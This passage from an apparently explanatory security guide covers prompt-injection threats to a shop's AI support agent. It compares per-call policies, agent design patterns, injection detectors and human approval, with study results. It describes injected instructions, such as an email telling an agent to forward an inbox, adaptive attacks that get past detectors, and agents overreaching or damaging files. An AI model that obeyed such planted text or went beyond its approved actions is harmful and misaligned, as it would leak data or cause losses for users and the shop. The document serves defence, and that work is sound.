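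Designers often restore some access so that the agent can do its job, which can reopen the attack path they had closed. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested this with a coding agent that sometimes had to upload a report. In a sandbox with no network, attacks did no observed harm, but the agent completed only 12 of 24 ordinary runs in the larger test. The researchers then let a program outside the sandbox deliver requests to one approved service. The uploads worked again, but the program also delivered secrets to that service when an injection added them to a request. The study was small and used one model, but this weakness doesn't depend on the model, because the rule checked only where a request was going, not what it contained.

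### Checking each tool call

A per-call policy checks both the tool and the values the model has written. Progent, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, blocks any call that no rule allows. Because different tasks need different calls, a language model writes the rules for each task. In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The policy-writing model sees only the user's request, so it allows a search for Alice's email and nothing else.
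2. Alice's list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy-writing model proposes rules that allow the agent to read those emails and post the summary.
3. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, compares the old and new policies. If the new one allows any additional call, somebody or something has to approve it.
4. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the policy-writing model falls for it and proposes a rule that allows this, the solver identifies the rule as an expansion, which the approver can refuse.

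If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The agent's permissions can therefore shrink automatically but never grow without approval. In the tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

Progent greatly reduced successful attacks on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB, even though the researchers approved every expansion automatically to represent a careless user. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, later tested it on harder tasks, in which the agent has to revise its plan as it learns more. All these results used GPT-4o, now an old model, and the attack success rates are shares of test scenarios:

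| Benchmark | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | 79.4% without, 76.3% with |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | About the same |
| AgentDyn | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% without, 6.7% with |

Progent's collapse on AgentDyn is a serious problem. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan, so that benchmark hardly tests whether Progent can adapt its rules. On AgentDyn, where tasks are longer, Li and colleagues found that small mistakes in the rules accumulated until Progent blocked almost every useful tool. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, task completion fell less steeply, from 52% to 25%, so a current model might do better.

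Some evidence suggests that Progent also withstands attackers who know about it. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) ran Progent with a small open model. It cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks, which raised the success rate only slightly. *guardscope* (2026), a study of what such controls check, overlooks these when it calls Narisetty and colleagues' test the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. Still, Narisetty and colleagues used a single handwritten attack, which involved far less effort than training Gray Swan's attacker.

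Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not cover attacks that use only the calls a task needs, attacks on the agent's written answers, or expansions that a user wrongly approves. It also assumes that the user is honest, but at the shop the user may be the attacker, and a policy based on the ticket would then be based on the attacker's own words.

The shop's engineers can write the rules themselves and take the values from the order system, as with the single-use refund token. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark that includes agents with access to email and cryptocurrency wallets, offers some support for handwritten rules. Adding seven such rules to a standard set reduced attack success to 0% with little effect on ordinary work, although the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks.

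### Designing the agent around untrusted text

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a strict principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They describe six patterns that apply this principle to different degrees:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
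|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get it to pick the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change values in those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about one document |
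| Dual model | One model has tools but never reads outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | Falsify what the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside data arrives | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query |

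One case study describes an agent that answers questions by writing SQL and analysing the results in Python. In the simplest design, the model reads each result and decides what to query next, so an instruction stored in a table cell can steer it. In the safer design, the model writes the query and the analysis code without seeing any rows. The code then processes the results and draws the charts, so an instruction in a cell has no effect because no model reads it.

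As a result, the agent can no longer check whether the results answer the question and try again if they don't. The person asking can still attack the model through the question, so the Python code needs a sandbox and the database needs its own access rules. This design would suit the shop's reporting agent for suppliers, but it would not stop a supplier from combining permitted totals to work out one customer's spending, because that attack doesn't involve an injection.

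For the support agent, the shop could use context minimisation. One model reads the ticket and fills in a form with fixed choices, such as "refund" and "arrived broken". Another writes the reply from the form and the order record without seeing the ticket. A hostile ticket could then cause the first model to pick the wrong choices but could not dictate the reply. The reply would also leave out anything the form has no field for, such as a question about whether the replacement will arrive before a birthday.

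### Injection detectors

A detector reads incoming text and estimates whether it contains an attack. It is easy to add and requires no change to what the agent can do. But the shop can't rely on it to stop a determined attacker. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on twelve defences that work on the text or the model. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks.

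Detectors also work poorly when legitimate text contains instructions. On AgentDyn, the detector ProtectAI stopped nearly every attack on GPT-4o, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks. Another detector, PromptGuard2, left ordinary work intact but only reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 38% to 27%. Support desk tickets would cause the same difficulty, since they can also contain legitimate instructions.

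A detector can still be useful if its false alarms cause little trouble. Suppose one catches 90% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Customers forward 14,600 documents a year, 15 of them hostile. The detector would catch 13 or 14 of those and wrongly flag about 146 others, or fewer than three a week, which staff could easily check. Running it on every ticket would add ten false alarms a day.

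### Human approval

People who see many approval requests stop reading them carefully, a problem known as approval fatigue. This weakens human approval as a control, even though it seems safer than any filter because a person can consider the purpose of an action.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

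Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than real users because their own data was not at risk. But real users approve 97% of such requests. They reject 39% of Claude's plans, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge, although some of those rejections must be disagreements about the work. The classifier can also fail, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

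Letting people set rules in advance does not necessarily improve protection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds each supervised a simulated agent for 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Those who first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who decided on each action individually. The rule-setting group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and its members personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

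People also need to see what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of the reports, the approval request showed a command without making its effect clear.

Human approval works best when reviewers get few decisions and good evidence for each. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day can be safer than one that sends five hundred, though it bases this on modelling, not a study of people. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how software can keep the number down by blocking actions that are never acceptable, allowing low-risk ones, and sending the rest to a person.

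At the shop, the refund service would refuse any refund above the maximum for the order and pay small ones that match the delivery record. Suppose that leaves five requests a day for a clerk to review. The clerk would see the customer's photograph of the broken kettle, the delivery record and the customer's earlier refunds, as well as the agent's summary.

### Matching controls to threats

None of these controls handles all three of the shop's main threats:

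| Control | Mass data theft | Refund fraud | Deletion | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing authority | Limits a ticket to one customer's records | Limits a ticket to one order | Leaves the agent unable to delete the database | Flaws in the filter; credentials that someone adds later |
| Per-call policy | Blocks email to other addresses | Blocks wrong amounts and cards | Blocks deletion calls | Harm done through permitted calls |
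| Design patterns | Keep planted text from choosing actions | Little effect on a false claim | Keep planted text from choosing actions | Wrong choices and false values |
| Detector | Catches some injections | Misses lies, which contain no injection | Catches some injections | Attacks reworded to get past it |
| Human approval | Little help if data leaves in routine replies | Helps if the clerk sees evidence | Helps if requests are rare and clear | Tired or misinformed approvals |

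For data theft and deletion, the shop should remove authority from the agent first and use the other controls as backup. For refund fraud, it needs both the refund service's limits and the clerk, because much of that fraud consists of plausible lies.

### When the threat model is finished

A threat model can always grow, so the shop needs to treat it as finished once every tool has an owner, every security property has a layer that enforces it, and every accepted risk has a named person responsible for it.

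A tool's owner is the person who is responsible for its permissions and can switch it off. The delivery company wrote the lookup script, but someone at the shop has to own it, because otherwise nobody will check its updates.

The enforcing layer must be separate from the model. Narisetty and colleagues recall three requirements from the 1970s for any component that enforces access rules: every request passes through it, attackers can't tamper with it, and it is small enough to verify. The database's filter enforces the shop's rule about rows, the mail service the rule about addresses, and the refund service the rule about payments. No layer can enforce "every reply is accurate", so the engineers must remove it from the list of properties and record inaccurate replies as a risk.

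Someone with the authority to accept each remaining risk then signs for it. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agents with partners in four other countries, and its notice lists accountability gaps among the new risks. The shop's list might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Risk that remains | Estimate | Expected loss per year | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|
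| A flaw in the filter exposes every customer | 0.1% chance of losing $2 million | $2,000 | Ana Ruiz, engineering |
| Someone leaves a credential on the machine that can delete the database and backups | 0.1% chance of losing $3 million | $3,000 | Ana Ruiz, engineering |
| Ten accounts collect $200 each per 30 days until a review on day 60 | 60% chance of losing $4,000 | $2,400 | Tom Beck, finance |
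| The agent sends a customer a misleading reply | No reliable estimate | Unknown | Mei Tan, support |

The three estimates total $7,400 a year, compared with $178,000 for the original arrangement. Both 0.1% figures are guesses about the shop's own engineering, so instead of relying on them, the shop should test the filter and search the machine for credentials.

Some changes make part of the threat model out of date:

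- **A new tool:** add it to the inventory and check what it makes possible in combination with the existing tools.
- **A new credential or a broader permission:** repeat the search for everything the agent can reach.
- **A new model, safeguard or fallback:** test again how often attacks succeed. If the supplier is new, also reconsider what it can see and change.
- **A new content source, including memory:** work out who can write to it and which sessions will read it.
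- **A new group of users:** check who they are, what they can see and what they might want.
- **An incident or a newly published attack:** revise the likelihoods and check that the enforcing layers would have stopped it.

Some of these changes happen without anyone at the shop deciding on them. A model supplier can alter its fallbacks, and a hosting company can change what an old token permits. The engineers should therefore also repeat the inventory on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, even if they believe nothing has changed.
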